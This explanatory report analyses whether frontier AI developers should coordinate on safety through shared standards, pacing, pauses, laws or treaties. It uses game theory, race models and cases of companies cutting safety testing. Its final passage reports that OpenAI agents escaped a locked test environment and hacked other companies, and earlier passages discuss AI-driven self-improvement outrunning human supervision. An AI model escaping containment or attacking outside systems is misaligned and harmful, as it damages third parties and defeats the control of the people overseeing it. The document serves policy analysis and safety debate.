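# Coordination among large AI developers: the case for and against joint governance of frontier training

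## What would AI developers coordinate on, and who would have to take part?

Coordination among AI developers means that the companies building the most capable AI models follow shared practices or limits instead of each deciding for itself. It can range from exchanging accident reports to a joint halt, and governments can join, require or prohibit it. The idea of slowing AI down together goes back at least to a 2023 open letter, and in 2026 the heads of several leading companies spoke in favour of a version of it.

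### Frontier training and the companies that do it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine how it responds to an input. Training means finding good values for them. A program shows the model vast amounts of text, code and images, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the parameters slightly, over and over. Later rounds reward the model for completing tasks well. Training runs on specialised chips in data centres, and people in the field call the chips, data centres and electricity together "compute". Frontier training means training the most capable general models at a given time, which takes the most compute, and a frontier developer is a company that does it. Since the frontier moves with every release, anyone writing rules for it has to specify which models they cover. A common way to do this is to set a compute threshold,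 an amount of training compute above which the rules apply.

Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the companies people sometimes call "frontier labs". Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google the Gemini models. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also train large general models. Anthropic had the best public model in early December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reported a score of 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models released at different times.

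The developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The leading ones are Chinese: Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Zhipu, which makes GLM; and DeepSeek. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public proprietary model first reached its score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. These figures fluctuate, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in early November. The figures also leave out any stronger models that the leading developers have not released.

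Other estimates of the Chinese lag vary. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous twelve months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% by October. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could widen to as much as nine months because of export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. These estimates are hard to reconcile because a percentage on a benchmark does not convert into months.

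The size of the gap affects who would have to take part. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped improving their models, Moonshot at its recent speed would match their public models in roughly three months. It might well take longer, because a follower that has been learning from the leaders' models would have no new ones to learn from. Still, if the three American companies meant to halt for a year, they would need the Chinese developers to join them, or a good reason to expect those developers to slow down too.

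### Forms of coordination, from lightest to heaviest

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven ways rival developers could work together on safety, all of them arrangements among companies. Stronger measures beyond these seven include limits on the speed of development, binding law and agreements between governments.

The least demanding form of coordination is sharing information about incidents and methods. A developer whose model misbehaves in testing warns the others, and developers share techniques that work so the others don't have to rediscover them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement of this kind in March 2025. Felstead found very few public details about how it works.

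Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety evaluations on the other's models, reasoning that an outside tester catches what the builder has overlooked. The exercise covered only models that were already public, which Felstead considers a shortcoming because any problem found at that stage has already reached customers. Felstead also lists pooling compute for safety work, so that smaller companies can run intensive tests, and jointly building models for use in evaluations.

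Common safety standards require more of each company, because it must accept a minimum that it did not set alone. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch this body by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. What it could do to a member that ignored them is still undecided. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Standards like these do not limit how fast a company can move on once it passes the tests.

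Developers could go further and agree on pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The best-known proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive called on frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Training would continue, but each company would take adequate time to align and safeguard its models. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access inside a developer, would confirm that it had done so. The chief worry behind the proposal is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors and progress becomes too fast for people to supervise.

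A pause is a temporary stop to some or all frontier training. The most detailed scheme is the "coordinated pausing" that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. As Felstead describes it, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and holds back related research. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same. Everyone then studies the capability and puts safeguards in place, and work resumes only once certain safety thresholds are met. Test results determine when the pause starts and ends, so nobody has to choose a date in advance, but somebody has to decide what counts as failing.

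OpenAI's charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. Felstead points out that the charter gives no firm criteria for which projects qualify or what counts as close, which leaves OpenAI a great deal of room to decide that the condition has not been met.

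Under a binding rule, a state holds companies to a limit. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act is a working example, although it comes from a bloc of countries rather than a single nation. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report on them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for the United States that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also cap speed so that recursive self-improvement never runs in full, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. Such a law would bind every frontier developer at once, at least within the country that passes it.

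Agreements between states come last in the order from light to heavy. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. In the same month, as Stan notes, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, though a joint call commits nobody to anything specific. The order is only rough, since the hotline involves two rival governments but requires about as little of them as the Frontier Model Forum requires of its members.

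### Companies, governments and treaties

Arrangements differ in what they require and in who makes them. Coordination among firms is an agreement or shared practice between companies. Regulation is a rule that a state imposes on companies in its jurisdiction, whether or not they agree. An agreement between states commits governments, which must then make their own companies comply. A company that slows down on its own is doing none of these.

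The same pause can take several of these forms. In the four versions Alaga and Schuett described, developers might pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract to pause, hire the same auditor and each promise to obey its warnings, or pause because the law requires it. Much the same would happen inside the companies in each case, but their legal position would be very different because of antitrust law (competition law in Europe), which restricts agreements and conduct that suppress competition. Felstead sees considerable legal risk in the contract and none in the pause required by law.

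Public debate often confuses the three, and some real arrangements are easy to misclassify. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies that train frontier models should set up internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. The accord creates no new legal requirement, and Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms in much the same way. The accord is in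 substance coordination among firms, hosted by the government, though the president's signature makes it look like regulation.

The founders of the planned Standards Authority modeled it on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The three companies first wanted federal oversight too, but dropped it, Stan reports, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In July, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) compared the plans that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had each published. All three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States, but they already disagreed about how large a part the federal government should play.

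The distinction among the three matters because an objection to one may not apply to the others. The complaint that a joint slowdown is illegal collusion applies to agreements among firms, but not to a slowdown ordered by a legislature. The complaint that foreign rivals will race ahead counts against an American law and a pact among American companies, but much less against a treaty that includes China. A treaty has a different problem, because each government would need some way to check the other's compliance. Evidence that companies break voluntary promises, if anything, supports passing a law.

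In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the industry should not be left to police itself, least of all under a plan from the company that is currently winning. He is still closer to supporting coordination than opposing it. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and he calls the present contest between a few unencumbered companies a recipe for the worst outcomes.

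### Two claims to test

Two claims divide the people who argue about this, and both could be true.

One claim is that the growing scale of frontier training makes coordination necessary, and its supporters rely on two ideas from economics. An externality is a harm that falls on others, so the party causing it does not count it. If a model escapes its developer's control and attacks other people's computers, for example, much of the damage falls on strangers. In a collective action problem, all would gain if all held back, but each has a reason not to. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that experts gave this second explanation when more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for government help with pacing in July 2026. They said a company that slows down alone risks falling behind less cautious rivals. The claim is weaker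 if competition can also reward care. Amodei himself thinks it partly does, and he describes job candidates choosing Anthropic for some responsible practice and other companies then becoming more interested in it.

The other claim is that coordination entrenches the companies already ahead. Established companies can gain from standards they wrote themselves, rules that newcomers find costly to follow, or a limit on the pace of development that keeps competitors from overtaking them. The extreme case is regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Legislators have tried to guard against this by exempting small companies. According to the legal publication Lawfare, some AI measures apply only to developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more, and startups dispute that the exemption spares them the extra compliance work.

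## Why would the growth of AI training make coordination more necessary?

Growth in frontier training could strengthen the case for coordination for four reasons: the damage models can do, the speed of progress, the money at stake, and the small number of companies able to pay for training. These do not all require the same remedy, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

### Damage that falls on outsiders

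More capable models can do more harm, and much of that harm falls on people other than the developer. A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of the damage has reason to spend on prevention as if the damage were a tenth of its real size. Greater capability widens the gap between the damage and the developer's share of it, because the possible damage grows while a company cannot lose more than it is worth.

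Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that such dangers have arrived. He writes that his own company's Claude Mythos Preview showed how AI could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security, and that biological risks may soon follow. He proposes a law that would require outside testing of the largest models and let the government block a release.

Models below the frontier can also do harm. The Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* describes a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers built in a laboratory with a cheap open-source AI tool. The worm adapts its hacking strategy as it spreads from device to device. Nicolas Papernot, who led the work, warned that attacks have become so cheap that even an old laptop in a basement is worth hijacking to reach more valuable targets. Capability also helps defenders.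 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the protection of critical infrastructure as one reason to build stronger systems. So harm may not rise in proportion to capability, and some of it will come from models that a rule on frontier training would not cover.

Even where the argument holds, it would apply equally to a single developer with no rivals. It supports holding developers responsible for harm to others, which a government can do without an agreement among developers.

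### The speed of progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

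Fast progress strengthens the case for coordination mainly because legislatures are slow. Amodei points out that Congress can take several years to act. If the trend held for two of those years, models would have time horizons a hundred times longer than a law's drafters had in mind by the time it took effect. A handful of companies could agree sooner, but their agreement would also go out of date sooner and need frequent revision.

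The trend looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

It is much less clear how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and reward correct ones. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

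Figures from inside the companies are lower too. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore succeed half the time on tasks of a few hours at most, well short of METR's 27 hours. The gap is wider for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) found that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart at that success rate were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and AI would have to take over that research before it could build its own successors.

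A second sign of acceleration is that pretraining loss has been falling faster. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the probability a model gives to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year on average and now rises by about 17%.

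One fairly ordinary explanation for the jump, which gw (2026) argues for in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that two years of human research and a backlog of computing power then took effect together. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same chart as showing that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account.

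Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve in reply to OpenAI's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. The omission is large. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Two broader capability indexes also show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, a discrepancy that METR tried to explain in a note of 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The sevenfold figure is therefore a poor guide to how much faster AI as a whole is improving.

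The developers give different accounts of how much AI is speeding up their research. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results. METR found signs that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

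Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Things may have changed in between, since Google released several models that autumn. But the October report deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it was based on measurements.

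Anthropic's speed-up may also have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both speed-ups if Anthropic adopted it later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that AI labour has doubled the speed of progress, and takes this as evidence against the view that a shortage of compute would have prevented the speed-up. He still thinks such a shortage could slow progress later.

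The argument that legislatures are too slow doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement; it requires only that the present trend continue. The argument for pacing does largely depend on recursive self-improvement, and the developers' evidence for that is still mixed.

### Spending and the pressure to release

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. The total could reach $740 billion, about 80% more than in 2025. These sums cover far more than frontier training, since the companies also run data centres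 for customers of every kind, but they show how much money now depends on AI selling well. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) notes that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, which means they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in.

In principle, money already spent should not affect a company's decision to release a model, because the company cannot get it back either way. The pressure to release comes from lenders and landlords, who expect payment every month, and from chips losing value as better ones appear. Serving one more customer also costs little compared with training the model, so most of the revenue from an early release goes towards recovering the investment.

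A finished model also loses value quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that holds a model back for three months of extra tests would release it into a market where the same performance costs about half as much.

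This pressure affects the release of models more than their training. During a pause in training, a company could use the idle chips to serve existing customers and keep earning revenue. A joint pause might be profitable for a while, since nobody's current model would become outdated as quickly. The option a company with large debts can least afford is pausing while its rivals continue.

### Few companies at the frontier

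High training costs also limit the number of companies that have to agree. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. Training a model has a large fixed cost and running it costs little by comparison, so the average cost falls as sales grow. Scarce chips, data and skilled staff make entry harder still. They named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as the leading producers in 2023. The same three led at the end of 2026, so the market has stayed concentrated but has not yet become a monopoly.

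The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups can act together more easily. Suppose a shared benefit is worth V to a whole group and costs C to provide, and one member receives a fraction F of it. That member has reason to provide it alone if F × V is greater than C. With three equal members F is a third, but with a thousand it is a thousandth, and hardly anyone has reason to act. Members of a small group also notice when one of them stops contributing, and they have fewer agreements to negotiate, since three companies form only three pairs while twenty form 190.

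Only part of this applies to frontier training. A big shipping company might pay for a lighthouse by itself, and the lighthouse would work. A developer that slows down by itself achieves much less, because the fastest company determines when a dangerous capability first appears. Even a developer that stands to receive a large share of the benefit gains little until the others slow down too. The rest of Olson's argument does apply, since three companies can bargain easily and watch one another, and the largest training runs need data centres and power supplies that are hard to hide. But the people who would suffer most from an accident belong to the public, the largest and least organised group, so the three companies may find it easier to agree on terms that suit themselves than on terms that protect everyone else.

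Vipra and Korinek also saw a possible safety benefit in concentration. A producer with fewer rivals is under less pressure to release early and cut back on safety research. On that view, a concentrated market makes coordination both easier and less necessary.

### Cheaper capabilities and the companies that follow

Falling costs push the leading developers to move faster, but they also bring those developers' capabilities within reach of many others. Epoch AI gives the example of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, which cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months the cost had fallen 750-fold, to 0.04 cents, a much steeper drop than average. These figures cover only the use of a model, however, and a newcomer must first train one or obtain its weights.

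The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance has also fallen, though by a smaller factor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the compute needed fell about 44-fold in six years, or by a little less than half each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would need between three and four years to match the leader's current results.

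By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight models are about three months behind the leaders. Cheaper published methods alone can hardly explain so short a lag, although the comparison is rough because Patel and Han's experiments were tiny by frontier standards. The followers also have large budgets and unpublished methods. A halt by the leaders would end distillation from new models, but the followers would keep those budgets and methods. In the post that The Inquirer covered, Anthropic warned that a slowdown without global coordination could let the "least cautious" developers catch up.

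A rule that covers only the largest training runs governs the developers who reach a capability first but does little about those who reach it later. If the rule sets a fixed compute threshold, the models that fall below it will also become more capable each year, because reaching a given capability will take less compute.

The value of a delay depends on the danger. If AI might escape human control while building its successor, the first company to reach that point matters most, and a rule on the largest training runs applies where the risk is greatest. If the danger is that criminals will use AI to break into hospitals, the full danger is present once anyone can download a capable open-weight model, and a delay helps only if hospitals use the extra months to repair their systems.

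### What comes from scale and what from competition

If a single company did all frontier training, its models could still harm outsiders and improve faster than legislators could respond. The company would be under some pressure to earn back its investment, but it could delay a release without losing customers to a rival, and it would have nobody to coordinate with. The dangers that come from scale itself are reasons for regulation, regardless of how many companies are at the frontier.

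Because of competition, a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. As training grows, developers have more money at stake and so lose more when a rival overtakes them. The scale of training also keeps the number of leading companies small, which makes an agreement easier to reach but not more necessary. Developers need to coordinate, in addition to being regulated individually, only if companies that take more care really do lose out to competitors.

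## Does competition push AI developers to take less care?

Whether a careful developer loses out depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, offers a simple way to work through the possibilities.

### A game between two developers

Suppose two developers each choose either to finish their safety work before releasing a model (care) or to cut it short (racing). If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one races, it gets 8 because it reaches customers first, and its careful rival gets 2. If both race, each gets 3, because neither gets ahead and both sell riskier models. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and the other's follow the same pattern.

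| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 6 | 2 |
| Developer races | 8 | 3 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8 rather than 6 if the rival is careful, and 3 rather than 2 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 3 each, although they could have had 6 each by being careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gets more by racing. A mutual promise to be careful would hold only if somebody could punish the one who broke it.

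If the payoff for racing alone falls from 8 to 5, perhaps because some customers leave for the more careful rival, each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Being careful then yields 6 rather than 5 if the rival is careful, but 2 rather than 3 if the rival races. If the rival is careful with probability p, the expected payoff is 6p + 2(1 − p) for being careful and 5p + 3(1 − p) for racing, so being careful is better when p is above 50%. This game is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. The developers mainly need to trust each other, because neither wants to break an agreement that it expects the other to keep.

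Customers can leave a reckless developer only if there is a careful one to switch to, so they lower the payoff to racing alone but not the payoff when everyone races. A fine of 3 on any developer that races would lower both payoffs, to 5 and 0 respectively. Each developer would then do better by taking care, whatever its rival did, so the developers would not need to trust each other.

### Why developers may spend too little on safety

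Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the general argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), while all three were at OpenAI. Companies in most industries make their products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose rules. Askell and colleagues argued that all three pressures are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and even its developer finds its safety hard to measure. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. Regulators lack technical knowledge, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. So a developer might spend too little on safety even if it had no rivals.

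Competition adds to the problem because safety work takes time and money that a developer could use to move faster. The first company to offer a new kind of system can win customers who later find it costly to switch, and it can secure scarce chips and staff. If one developer cuts its safety work to get ahead, the others fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. In the worst case, this continues until even the winner gains almost nothing.

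The argument depends on at least a moderate advantage to going first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledged that there may not be one. Companies that enter a market later can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies have found that they often do better. The short lag of open-weight models behind the frontier, about three months at the end of 2026, could support either side. A short lead is worth less than a long one, but a developer with a rival close behind also loses its position sooner if it stops to run more tests. Askell and colleagues expected close competition to make cooperation harder.

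They identified five factors that favour cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in the game above. "High trust" means a higher probability p that the rival will be careful. "Shared upside" raises the 6 that each developer gets when both are careful. "Low exposure" raises the 2 that a careful developer gets when its rival races. "Low advantage" lowers the 8 for racing alone. "Shared downside" lowers the 3 for racing together, for instance because an accident at one company would damage public trust in all of them.

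OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives everyday examples. Electronics manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that switched had little to fear from one that did not (low exposure). A maker of USB connectors would gain nothing by ignoring the standard, because its connectors would not fit most devices (low advantage).

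How much a factor helps depends on the game. In the stag hunt, raising the careful developer's payoff from 2 to 2.5 lowers how confident it must be that the other developer will also take care, from 50% to 33%. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change has no effect because racing still has the higher payoff whatever the other developer does.

Askell and colleagues proposed four strategies, none of which requires companies to stop competing on price or quality. First, developers and others should correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. Second, developers should work together on shared research problems, including safety. Third, they should open more of their work to outside scrutiny, so that each can see whether the others are being careful. Fourth, those who meet high standards should be rewarded with, for example, public credit, more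 business or early access to new chips, while the law could penalise those who do not.

The first three strategies mostly build trust, so they would work best if developers were in a stag hunt. Only the last could do much about a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated interaction also helps, because a developer that takes less care can expect its rivals to respond later. But Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid progress would leave less time to respond, making the contest more like a game played once. Recursive self-improvement could therefore weaken voluntary cooperation when the danger was greatest.

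### A race with a finish line

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models care as a matter of degree, which a game with two options cannot do. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

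A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity both lower the safety level. A higher µ raises it, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

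Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
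| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information is dangerous in this model because it lets the leading team take as little care as it can get away with. A leader that knows the runner-up is far behind can be careful, but one that knows the runner-up is close cuts its precautions until overtaking it would require more risk than the runner-up is willing to take. Teams that know nothing cannot adjust in this way. Public information can still be safer than private information when µ and enmity are both low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, since the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took chances.

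The result about information and the advice to be more open need not conflict, because they concern different facts. Askell and colleagues wanted developers to show one another how careful they were being, while the model is about knowing who is ahead. An embedded evaluator could in principle report on a developer's precautions without revealing how capable its next AI system is. Public rankings of AI models reveal capability but little about care. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

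The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for real companies and the model assumes a single race with one winner, unlike the continuous-time models of 2026. It also assumes that less care means more speed, but some safety work makes an AI model more useful, and a developer has no reason to cut that. Still, the race model gives a reason to expect more danger from a close race between hostile teams than from a one-sided race between friendly ones.

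### What developers have done under pressure

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for testing its models' safety (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* recounts that testers had recently had only days for their evaluations, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one called the change "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the model being tested was o3 and that the newspaper's sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

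All three articles rely on the same eight people, so they count as one piece of evidence. That evidence is useful because the sources described the motive as well as the change. The number of days spent testing is a weaker measure of care, because a developer can reuse tests from an earlier model, and OpenAI has described giving outside evaluators access to early versions of its models. Still, the sources complained that testing had become less thorough as well as shorter.

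Two developers' safety policies also take rivals' behaviour into account. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The conditions limit the adjustments OpenAI could make, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

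Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The promise had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the new version the policy's most significant update so far. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons.

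The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains the policy change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic therefore changed its policy in anticipation of competitive pressure, and the change is not evidence that a pause had already harmed the company.

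Some commitments in the new policy depend on what competitors do, as in a stag hunt. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, Anthropic will match or exceed their standard and delay its own work until it does. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. The theory predicts the greatest pressure to cut corners when a careless competitor is close behind. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay in that case, although the company would "strongly consider" pausing.

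Companies have an interest in blaming competition for decisions that also make them money. Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for its new policy as well, writing in the announcement that its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place.

AI companies' employees have less reason to make excuses than the companies do. The employees who signed the July 2026 petition on pacing blamed "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

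Axios also reports a counterexample, in which a developer with close rivals did stop, at least for a while. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause came after the danger had become visible and embarrassing, so competition might do the most damage to precautions against accidents that have not happened yet.

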